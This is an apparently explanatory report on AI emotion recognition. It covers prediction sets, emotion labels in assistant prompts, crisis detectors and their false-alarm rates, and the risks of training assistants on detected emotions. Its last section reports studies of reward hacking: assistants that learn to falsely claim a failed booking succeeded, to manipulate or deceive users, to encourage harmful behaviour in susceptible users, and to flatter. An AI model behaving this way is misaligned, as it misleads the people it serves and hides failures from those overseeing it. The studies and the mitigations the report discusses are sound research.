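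Coverage may also be high only because the sets are large. The procedure computes a score for each emotion and excludes the emotion when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 10 for a 90% guarantee. With five calibration clips in a batch, the score can't exceed 6. Every set would then contain every emotion, which guarantees coverage but gives an assistant no information.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all clips. Coverage could be 95% for nine in ten users and 45% for the rest. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset's label, not to what the speaker felt.

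EmoRouter uses the size of the sets to decide how much evidence to process. A multimodal language model first receives only the transcript. If the set contains at most one emotion, the system gives its top answer. Otherwise it adds the sound and, if the set is still too large, the video. On the sitcom dataset MELD, Qwen3-Omni took 0.21 seconds per clip with text alone and 4.12 seconds with all three channels. Its weighted F1 was slightly lower with all three (59.0 compared with 60.3). Across four datasets and three models, EmoRouter scored at least as high as using every channel and cut processing time by 68% to 95%.

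EmoRouter can stop early to save time even when the answer is still uncertain. If the threshold requires a probability of at least 0.5 and the estimates for three emotions are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, no emotion qualifies and the set is empty. EmoRouter then stops and gives the top answer, just as it would for a clear case. It also stops at the transcript when the words look clearly positive, so it might never process the flat voice that could signal sarcasm in "great, that's just perfect".

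EmoRouter also lacks the formal guarantee. It tries many error rates on the calibration clips and keeps those for which the sets shrink most as it adds channels. Because the calibration clips influenced this choice, they are no longer interchangeable with a new clip. Yu, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and use the size of a set only as a signal for when to stop adding channels. A developer who needed the guarantee could choose the error rates on one group of clips and calculate the thresholds on another.

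## What happens when an assistant acts on an emotion estimate

An estimate such as "happy, 49%" can help or harm someone only once software acts on it. In late 2026, estimates affect an assistant's behaviour in four main ways: as labels in a language model's prompt, inside a voice model that adapts without producing a label, through a detector that looks for distress, and as notes kept for later conversations. Developers can find errors much more easily in some of these designs than in others, and some errors last much longer.

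### Emotion labels in the prompt

Hume AI sells a voice interface called EVI, which developers can connect to a language model of their choice. EVI transcribes the user's speech, scores it for 48 expressions and adds the top three to the transcript, for example "very happy, quite anxious, moderately amused". The developer writes instructions for how the language model should respond to these labels. Hume AI's *Prompt Engineering for EVI* includes sample instructions to express sympathy if the user is "quite sad", entertain a user who is "very bored", mention aloud any mismatch between the user's words and tone, and answer sarcasm with humour.

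The user with the wrong train ticket probably doesn't want a joke, so a booking service would need a different rule, such as checking the last booking whenever the user's words are positive but their tone isn't. Developers can write that rule in plain English and look up the labels afterwards to find out why a reply went wrong.

Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* says the scores estimate how likely human observers are to interpret the speech in a certain way, and don't imply that the person feels the emotion. This caveat is easily lost, because the language model receives only the words "quite sad" and an instruction to be sympathetic. Hume's scoring model uses patterns in the user's language as well as the voice, so the word "perfect" may influence the label that is supposed to reveal the mismatch. Neither document gives an error rate for the labels.

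### Voice models that adapt directly

Google's Gemini Live takes in sound and answers in speech, with no emotion label in between. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes an affective dialog setting that lets the model adapt its response style to the user's expression and tone. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says developers need this setting only for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that it doesn't apply to the current Gemini 3.8 Live. Google Cloud says another optional feature, which lets the model stay silent when nobody is addressing it, is now built in. It doesn't say the same of affective dialog, so developers have to test whether the newer model adapts to tone.

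A developer can test an assistant by playing it the same request in a calm voice and a frustrated one and comparing the replies. Without an emotion label to inspect, though, the developer can't tell whether the model missed the frustration or rightly ignored it, and can't set a confidence threshold. Jing and Laban found that one audio model named emotions somewhat less accurately when words and voice conflicted. But they asked the model for a label, and a model that only adjusts its tone could respond to emotion better or worse than its labels suggest.

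### Distress detectors

The detectors with the most serious consequences screen for signs of suicide, self-harm or another crisis rather than everyday irritation. Most of those described here analyze the text of the conversation.

In 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of the model the user had chosen. Users reacted strongly when OpenAI began testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone the detector misjudges may therefore notice only that the assistant's manner has changed.

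OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later feature with larger consequences, which lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If the detector finds signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact, and trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. The alert gives only the general reason and no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that the alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

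Anthropic's assistant Claude shows a banner with helplines. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system triggers the banner, that users can dismiss it, and that it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic prefers unneeded offers of help to missed cases. In an account of its safeguards, the company notes that the detector also flags fiction about suicide. A novelist who feels well can get the banner because the detector responds to what the text is about.

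Both companies publish figures on how their models respond to people in crisis, but the documents don't include how often the detectors miss a case or raise a false alarm. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. That model is a year old, and newer ones may do better.

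Detecting a crisis helps only if the assistant responds well. *DistressBench* (2026) tested models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 70.3% on pointing to practical help, but only 46.0% on de-escalation.

The most detailed error rates for a product in use concern Ash, a mental-health app. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations; most of the team work for the company that makes the app. A language model flagged 800 of the conversations for possible suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's live detector had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found 80 real cases, so the detector caught at most 85% of the real cases among the 800 conversations (456 of 536), and less if some of its own alarms were false.

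Ash's chat model, which works separately from the detector, had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. All three failures involved self-harm, and in one of them the user had written only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH". Another user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When they later wrote only in this code, the detector did not trigger.

### Notes kept between conversations

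An error in a stored note can affect more conversations than an error in a label or a banner, which usually affects only one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of risk written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT uses them in later conversations if a serious concern arises. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes could still contain serious mistakes with that average accuracy, and a user who doesn't know about a note can't correct it.

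Tutoring products store emotional information to adapt lessons to the learner. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a Chinese business news report from an AI conference in Shanghai, describes a tutoring agent called Aixue that uses the learner's understanding, changes in emotion and a memory of earlier lessons to adjust the wording and pace of its teaching. At the same conference, the social app Soul showed a voice-first model that responds to perceived emotion, and makers of companion robots are adding similar models. The reporter found that noise in the hall and people's chance expressions made the estimates less stable and accurate, but the article gives no error rates. If a tutoring agent misclassifies concentration as boredom and stores that estimate, it may start the next lesson at the wrong pace.

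### How many alarms are real

Acute distress is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thoughts. When a condition is this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

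Suppose that 0.5% of conversations involve acute distress, and that a detector catches 90% of them and also raises an alarm in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 conversations, 50 involve distress and the detector catches 45. It also raises about 498 false alarms in the other 9,950. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.90}{0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.0045}{0.05425} = 8.3\%.$$

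Flags can look much more reliable in published tests because those tests contain far more crises. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of a filter's suicide flags were right, but about 14% of its test conversations concerned suicide. The table shows what the 87.5% would become if such conversations were rarer and the filter's other error rates stayed the same.

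| Detector | Real cases | Real cases caught | False alarms among other cases | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| Suicide filter, on its own test set | 14% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Suicide filter, recalculated | 0.5% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 18% |
| Suicide filter, recalculated | 0.05% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 2% |
| Judge that audited Ash | 1% | 100% | 0.8% | 55% |

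The last row comes from 600 randomly chosen conversations that clinicians read without knowing the judge's answers. The judge flagged all six conversations that contained real risk, along with five that did not. With so few cases, the share of risky conversations it catches could be as low as 54%. Its flags are more often correct partly because it rarely flags harmless conversations, and partly because people at risk are more common among users of a mental-health app than among users of a general assistant.

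Developers can change how sensitive a detector is just by choosing a different model, even if they don't mean to. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models screened the same 3,000 items for crises. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The three disagreed on only 6.8% of the items, so they mostly flagged the same ones, but Claude flagged about 50% more than GPT-5.

### False alarms over a long conversation

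A detector that checks every message has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

Real errors aren't independent, because someone who writes dark jokes or has a naturally flat voice will trigger the detector repeatedly, while other people may never trigger it. In the extreme case, 5% of people trigger it on every turn and nobody else ever does, so a randomly chosen person has only a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

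A case in between is more realistic. Suppose that the detector raises a false alarm on 32% of turns for one user in ten and on 2% of turns for everyone else, which still averages 5%. The chance of at least one in 20 turns is then

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.68^{20}) + 0.9 \times (1 - 0.98^{20}) = 40\%.$$

Fewer conversations contain a false alarm, but the total number of false alarms hasn't changed. The worst-affected tenth of users get more than six each on average. If they belong to a group that the system was already worse at recognising, an average rate of 5% hides most of the problem. Anthropic's two-hour pause limits how often such a user sees the banner but doesn't prevent the first one.

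Missed cases are also correlated across turns. If a user writes in a private code, the detector may miss them on every turn for the same reason, so a longer conversation doesn't necessarily make detection more likely.

Running a detector several times on the same conversation can remove some inconsistent alarms. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations and followed up the 576 that it flagged at least once. It had flagged 318 of these only once or twice, and none of the 318 involved a person at risk who had received no crisis resources. The team therefore required at least three flags for the next batch.

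Ordinary emotion labels are wrong far more than 5% of the time. If a system labels every turn and is right 75% of the time, a 20-turn conversation will contain about five wrong labels. An assistant that changes its manner after each label would seem erratic, so it makes more sense to wait for several consistent labels before adapting.

### How sure to be before acting

Whether an alarm justifies action depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is in distress, and suppose that a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The expected cost is $9p$ if the assistant does nothing and $1-p$ if it acts. Acting is cheaper when

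$$9p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.10.$$

Only 8.3% of the illustrative detector's alarms are real, so an assistant should ignore them if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, acting on every alarm over 10,000 conversations would cause 543 units, with 498 from false alarms and 45 from the five missed cases. Never acting would cause only 450. If a missed case is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the totals are 998 and 5,000, and acting is clearly right. A detector that gives a separate probability for each conversation would let the assistant act on only the strongest alarms.

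The harm from a false alarm depends on the action. A banner that the user can dismiss does very little harm, so a threshold of 1% or less may be reasonable. Alerting a relative could embarrass the user or damage a relationship, which justifies a higher threshold and OpenAI's human review. A developer who uses one threshold for both will either show too few banners or send too many alerts.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose that a detector was well calibrated on a test set in which 14% of conversations were crises, and that it now runs where only 0.5% are. If the conversations are otherwise similar, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by

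$$\frac{0.005/0.995}{0.14/0.86} = 0.031.$$

A stated probability of 50%, or odds of one to one, then becomes about 3%. An assistant that relied on the stated 50% would act, although the true probability is far below the 10% threshold.

### Whether people notice that the system is wrong

People often give an algorithm the benefit of the doubt when it misjudges their emotions, even though they should be able to notice the error easily. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) points out that they know how they feel and can compare the algorithm's interpretation with their own.

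In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 people wrote about emotional events while an "E-meter" supposedly showed how positive or negative their writing was. The meter moved at random, but participants still gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, "slightly accurate". Many tested it by typing positive words. Some noticed errors but excused them, and one said they hadn't given the meter enough to work with. Three wrote as if it could detect how they really felt behind what they had written. The sample is tiny, and four of the 12 used early versions, but the result is a reason not to treat customer satisfaction as evidence of accuracy.

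In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 each had two five-minute conversations with a humanoid robot and afterwards reported how they had felt. A face classifier matched their reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A language model that analysed the conversation's text matched them 45% of the time, even though it had more emotions to choose from. Participants still rated the statement that the robot understood their emotions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 after the first conversation and 4.0 after the second.

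The face classifier labelled 25 of 40 faces as disgusted or angry, although most participants said they were happy, calm or attentive. It labelled five of the eight participants who reported being attentive as disgusted. Dragut and colleagues attribute this to a "poker face" that people adopt when they concentrate on talking to a machine. An assistant that changed the subject whenever the classifier detected disgust would have interrupted some users who were paying attention.

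When participants told a story about a past fright, the text analysis tended to label them as currently scared, even if they found the memory funny. A distress detector can make the same error when someone describes a crisis they have recovered from.

### Whether being told an emotion changes the feeling

An estimate can also change what it is supposed to measure. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. One group was told that a high reading meant "stressed", another that it meant "alert and engaged", and a third got no interpretation. The interpretation significantly affected the emotions participants reported. Some participants set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

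If a voice assistant tells a tired user that they sound anxious, the user may agree. This would seem to confirm the estimate, but a company that collected such replies as labels would be recording the effect of its own suggestion.

Reactions to emotion estimates vary between people and situations. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) examined smartwatch readings that contradicted how users felt. People who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but readings that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. More positive readings cheered some users up, while a few felt that the watch was dismissing their negative emotions. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants who saw an analysis of the emotion in their own messages often disputed it. One hadn't intended to be negative and was surprised that the dashboard found negativity. Seeing the analysis may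 also have led participants to describe their emotions more explicitly, which would make it seem more accurate without any improvement in the software.

### Trust, disclosure and irritation

Misunderstandings can make people trust an assistant less with personal matters. In the diary study *Generative Confidants* (2026), 13 participants complained of replies that misunderstood their situation or gave misleading advice, the most common concern in the study. One participant described a traumatic childhood experience to an OpenAI system, which flagged the description under its content policy, and the exchange became awkward. After a false alarm like this, a person may decide not to mention the painful memory again, and the detector will then have less information if that person is later in danger.

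In Dragut and colleagues' study, participants lost interest when the robot made forced jokes or failed to adapt to their frustration. They gave one-word answers, didn't know what to say or changed the subject. The robot had instructions to evoke a particular emotion in each conversation, so that task, rather than recognition errors, may have caused some of these reactions.

Errors with small consequences seem to bother people less. *Challenges in Providing Automatic Affective Feedback in Instant Messaging Applications* (2017) evaluated an app that coloured incoming messages by their estimated emotion. Only 25% of users agreed that it predicted the colours correctly, but only 5% agreed that wrong colours harmed their chats, and 70% disagreed. Recipients can ignore the colour and still read the message, but users can't ignore an emotion estimate in the same way once an assistant has changed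 its reply or handed the conversation to another model.

### Where adaptation helped, and when asking is better

Adapting to emotion can be useful even with imperfect estimates. Half of the colour-coding app's users agreed that correct colours helped them read and respond to messages. In Dragut and colleagues' study, 12 of 20 people reported happiness after a robot tried to make them happy, but there was no control group, so it isn't clear how many would have enjoyed any friendly chat.

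The largest reported gains are in crisis situations. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safety summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm scenarios and by 52% in scenarios involving harm to others. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. OpenAI ran these tests itself and built them from difficult cases, so they don't measure how many people the feature helps in practice.

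An assistant can also ask the user. In the train example, the best question is "Did I get the day right?" The user can correct the booking whatever their mood, and the assistant doesn't have to name an emotion.

Asking the user makes sense when it has the lowest expected loss. Suppose that overlooking an irritated user has a loss of 9, apologising to and transferring a contented user has a loss of 1, and asking a short question always has a loss of 0.3. If the probability of irritation is $p$, the expected loss is $9p$ for carrying on as normal, $1-p$ for apologising and 0.3 for asking. Asking is therefore the best option when $p$ is between about 3% and 70%. The 15% that the earlier example gave to "angry" is well within that range, as are most of the uncertain estimates that emotion classifiers produce. Above 70%, the assistant should apologise and fix the booking.

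Repeated questions would become annoying, so asking would be worthwhile in fewer cases. A question like "You sound stressed, is that right?" could also suggest the answer. There is little good evidence on how people respond to such questions. Dragut and colleagues asked participants how they felt, but only before and after the conversations. A direct test would give one group an assistant that adapts without asking and another group one that asks, then compare how often each assistant solves the user's problem.

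### Legal limits and duties

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face and voice. A detector that analyses only what users write generally falls outside this definition, because the content of a message isn't biometric data. A call centre therefore can't use voice analysis to monitor its employees' moods, but the ban doesn't cover the same analysis of its customers. The Act treats such permitted uses as high-risk and requires companies to inform the people concerned. The ban would apply to a tutor like Aixue if a European school used it to infer pupils' emotions from their voices, but probably not if a family used it at home.

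China's Cyberspace Administration took almost the opposite approach in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user clearly said they intended to kill or harm themselves, a person had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Explicit statements are easier to detect than distress in general. But if a provider used the illustrative detector to decide when to step in, its staff would take over about twelve conversations for each one that involved acute distress.

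## What happens when an assistant is trained on users' detected emotions

An assistant that misjudges a user's mood may give one bad reply. If its developer also trains it on such estimates, the same misjudgement can change its replies to everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A classifier converts the user's reaction to each reply into a score, such as the probability it assigns to the label "happy". The training algorithm uses this score as the reward and makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers use a simulated user instead, a language model that plays a person and rates how that person feels after each reply.

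### When training favours the wrong reply

The score is the true reaction plus an error, and for training, what matters is the average error for each reply. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the assistant gives reply $y$, $h(y)$ is users' average true reaction to it and $b(y)$ is the classifier's average error, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bigl[h(y) + b(y)\bigr].$$

Errors in the detected emotions harm training when their average differs from one reply to another. Random errors that cancel out for every reply only slow training down, and an error that is the same for every reply does no harm because it leaves the ranking of replies unchanged.

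Suppose the assistant in the train example can either admit its mistake or announce success. The values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reply | True reaction | Average error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I booked the wrong day. Shall I change it to Friday?" | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| "All booked! Have a wonderful trip!" | 0.30 | +0.40 | 0.70 |

When the assistant admits its mistake, users look serious while they check the date, so the classifier scores their reaction slightly too low, at 0.55 instead of 0.60. When it announces success, they answer sarcastically or smile out of politeness, and the classifier scores their reaction far too high, at 0.70 instead of 0.30. If the assistant admits the mistake 90% of the time at first, its expected reward is 0.565 and the average true reaction is 0.57. Training can raise the reward to 0.70 by making the assistant announce success every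 time, but the true reaction then falls to 0.30. The worse reply gets the higher reward because the classifier's errors favor it by 0.45, while users' true reaction to it is only 0.30 lower.

Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a similar problem, automatic checkers that accept wrong answers, and showed that the data available during training are not, in general, enough to detect such errors.

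### Learning from real people's reactions

Early experiments with real people were fairly encouraging. In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary, Picard and colleagues used viewers' facial expressions to retrain a program that draws simple sketches. In a pilot with seven people, higher ratings of a sketch correlated with more contentment in the viewer's face (0.58) and less concentration (−0.58). The team then recorded 28 people's faces by webcam as they looked at 334 sketches, and retrained the program to draw sketches that would make people smile more and frown less. In a blind comparison, new users preferred the retrained program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

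The smiles were often misleading. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing and at their own face on the screen, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. But such smiles were probably about as common with good sketches as with bad ones, so they added noise without favouring bad sketches.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict a task's rewards directly from viewers' facial and head movements, without using emotion labels. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained six points for picking up a passenger, lost one for hitting a roadblock and lost five for hitting a parked car. Live reactions then helped an agent improve at the task. The signal was weak, however, and when six of the researchers tried to rank the three events from the viewers' reactions, only one did significantly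 better than chance. The viewers' pay also depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to be pleased only by good driving. An assistant's users have no comparable incentive to be pleased only by good performance.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used text rather than faces to detect users' reactions. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots and computed several rewards from them, including the sentiment of the user's next message and the number of times it contained "ha". Online workers then chatted with the retrained chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales. Among the chatbots trained on a single reward, the one trained on sentiment was rated highest, with a total of 15.4 points across the five scales, compared with 13.0 for the one trained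 on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes.

The margins of error overlap, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Users seldom voted, even when asked, while every message they typed had a sentiment. The best argument for emotional feedback is that people supply it all the time without extra effort.

In the same experiment, the retrained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original did, but their quality ratings were no better. They had become more cheerful and supportive, and users evidently responded to that.

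### Speech models rewarded by an emotion classifier

The clearest examples of models exploiting classifier errors come from speech synthesis, where the classifier scores the synthetic voice instead of a user's reaction. *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* (2021) bases the reward on how well a classifier recognises the intended emotion in that voice.

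Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found that a speech model trained in a similar way had started to produce mouth clicks and harsh "p" and "t" sounds. These earned high rewards from the classifier but sounded worse to people. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each version on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Speech model | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on emotional recordings, no reward | 3.52 | 3.72 |
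| Rewarded by the original classifier | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Rewarded by a more robust classifier | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The second model's naturalness rating was only 0.11 below the first's, which is within the margin of error, although the paper calls it "substantially lower". The clicks are better evidence of reduced naturalness than the ratings are. Listeners rated the second model's speech as slightly more expressive, so the classifier was probably rewarding some real improvement as well as the artefacts.

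*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a much more dramatic result from a related experiment, which involved training on several automatic speech quality scores, one at a time. With SCOREQ as the target, that score rose almost to its maximum while every independent measure fell sharply and the audio degenerated into padding. Training on two others, DNSMOS and Distill-MOS, did no measurable harm, even in a listening test with people. Nothing about the scores themselves indicated in advance which ones would fail.

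### Simulated users with emotion scores

Real reactions are slow to collect, so much recent work uses simulated users. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each of the assistant's replies, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score divided by 100 is the reward. Training on 500 scenarios raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 82.4. The trained model's mathematical ability hardly changed.

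The simulated user reports its own score in this design, so there is no classifier to misjudge a face. Errors can instead come from differences between simulated and real users. By default, the same language model simulated the users in training and in the test, so part of the gain could come from learning that model's preferences. Praise became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare. Training with a stricter, more reserved simulated user gave worse results (66.4), perhaps because the model received too few rewards to learn from.

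*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained model on simulated users who manipulated it or pressed it for unconditional approval. The trained model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, but did no better on a measure of how well it tracked the user's emotional state. A model can therefore get much better at improving a simulated user's mood without getting measurably better at recognising it.

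Later systems refine the reward. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in the simulated user's state after each reply, so a poor reply gets no credit for an existing good mood. *EIBench* (2026) scores distress separately from the user's willingness to trust the model, since relieving distress doesn't necessarily increase trust. But these rewards come from language models simulating users, and high scores are no evidence that real users feel better.

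### Pleasing users and serving them

A perfect classifier would remove the error $b(y)$ from the reward, but the assistant would still learn to maximise $h(y)$, how people actually react. Because people can enjoy flattery and be annoyed by corrections, a reward based on accurately detected emotions could still favour flattery over correction.

The largest test with real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Hearts are clicks rather than detected emotions, but they raise the same problem. The team compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts:

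| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on expert judgements. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This explains why the most heavily optimised version said goodbye turn after turn in some conversations. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Real users did leave more hearts, so this wasn't only a failure to predict their reactions. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to 13.

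In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the models learned to deceive or manipulate users. One was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error. Simulated users reacted badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it behaved properly with the rest.

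If the model can't tell which users want approval, it may become more lenient with everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They retrained the model with the share of these approval-seekers set at levels from 0% to 50%, then tested it on 1,000 posts in which Reddit users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The untrained model sided with 34% of the posters whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of approval-seekers in training, and didn't rise when there were none.

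Even when at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, the model's endorsement rose by 11 points on average, compared with 13 without the request. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. The change barely showed up on standard tests of flattery and empathy. Although the posts were real, the model was not trained with real users, so the size of the effect with them is unknown.

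Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a simple condition for such drift. If replies that agree with the user's stated belief get a higher average reward than replies that don't, training initially makes agreement more common. This can happen without any intention to flatter, and the condition is easy to check before training starts. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem also affects products.

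Dependence is harder to measure, because a user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot would come back, as a satisfied user would. Users of Meta's chatbot who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, and Han and colleagues treat this as a sign of satisfaction.

### What developers have tried

One repair is to keep the trained model close to the original. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $r(y)$ for the average reward of a reply, the best policy is then

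$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr).$$

In the booking example, the original model falsely announced success 10% of the time. Training raises this to 13% with a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) and to 69% with a weak one ($\beta = 0.05$). The penalty makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it, and it limits useful changes just as much.

Results with this penalty are mixed. In the 2019 chatbot experiments, models trained with it wrote realistic sentences, while those trained without it asked a question every turn and produced long strings of nonsense, because questions and length earned rewards. But the penalty didn't stop the collapse of the speech model trained on SCOREQ. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also found that, among models equally far from the original, those trained with more approval-seekers still endorsed at-fault posters more.

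A second approach is to combine several scores. In the speech-quality experiments, a reward that gave equal weight to transcription errors and two quality scores kept every independent measure at its starting level. *HPRO* (2026) pairs an emotion classifier with a speech recogniser, because training on emotion alone can make speech unintelligible. Combining scores works when they have different weaknesses. If a face classifier and a voice classifier both label politeness as happiness, for example, both would score the same bad reply highly.

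Retraining can also make the classifier less prone to error when its input is manipulated. For the third model in the listening test, Wang, Gao and colleagues retrained the classifier with less extreme labels, overlapping recordings and distortions designed to cause errors. Its accuracy on one Chinese dataset rose from 64.4% to 81.7%, and the speech model trained with it got the best ratings for both expressiveness and naturalness.

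None of this helps when the reaction is genuine but the reply is bad. Penalties for agreement are meant to address that case. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing, but when Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried penalties of their own design, the results varied between training runs. Williams and colleagues added safety training and used language models to filter out harmful conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

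Human checks supply information that the reward lacks. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of replies for correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, even partial auditing reduced the errors that the checker accepted and increased the share of correct answers. For an emotion reward, the equivalent would be asking some users how they felt and whether the assistant had solved their problem. The second question matters more, because a flattered user can truthfully report feeling good even if the problem remains unsolved.

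Developers can also wait for later outcomes before rewarding the assistant. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a model trained on emotion scores summed over several future turns, though again with simulated users. Rewarding later feelings isn't necessarily safer. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users who followed harmful advice enjoyed the result and then rated the assistant more highly, so it learned to encourage them. A booking service would do better to reward the assistant when the ticket matches the day the user asked for. The developer can still use the user's irritation to decide which bookings to check first.
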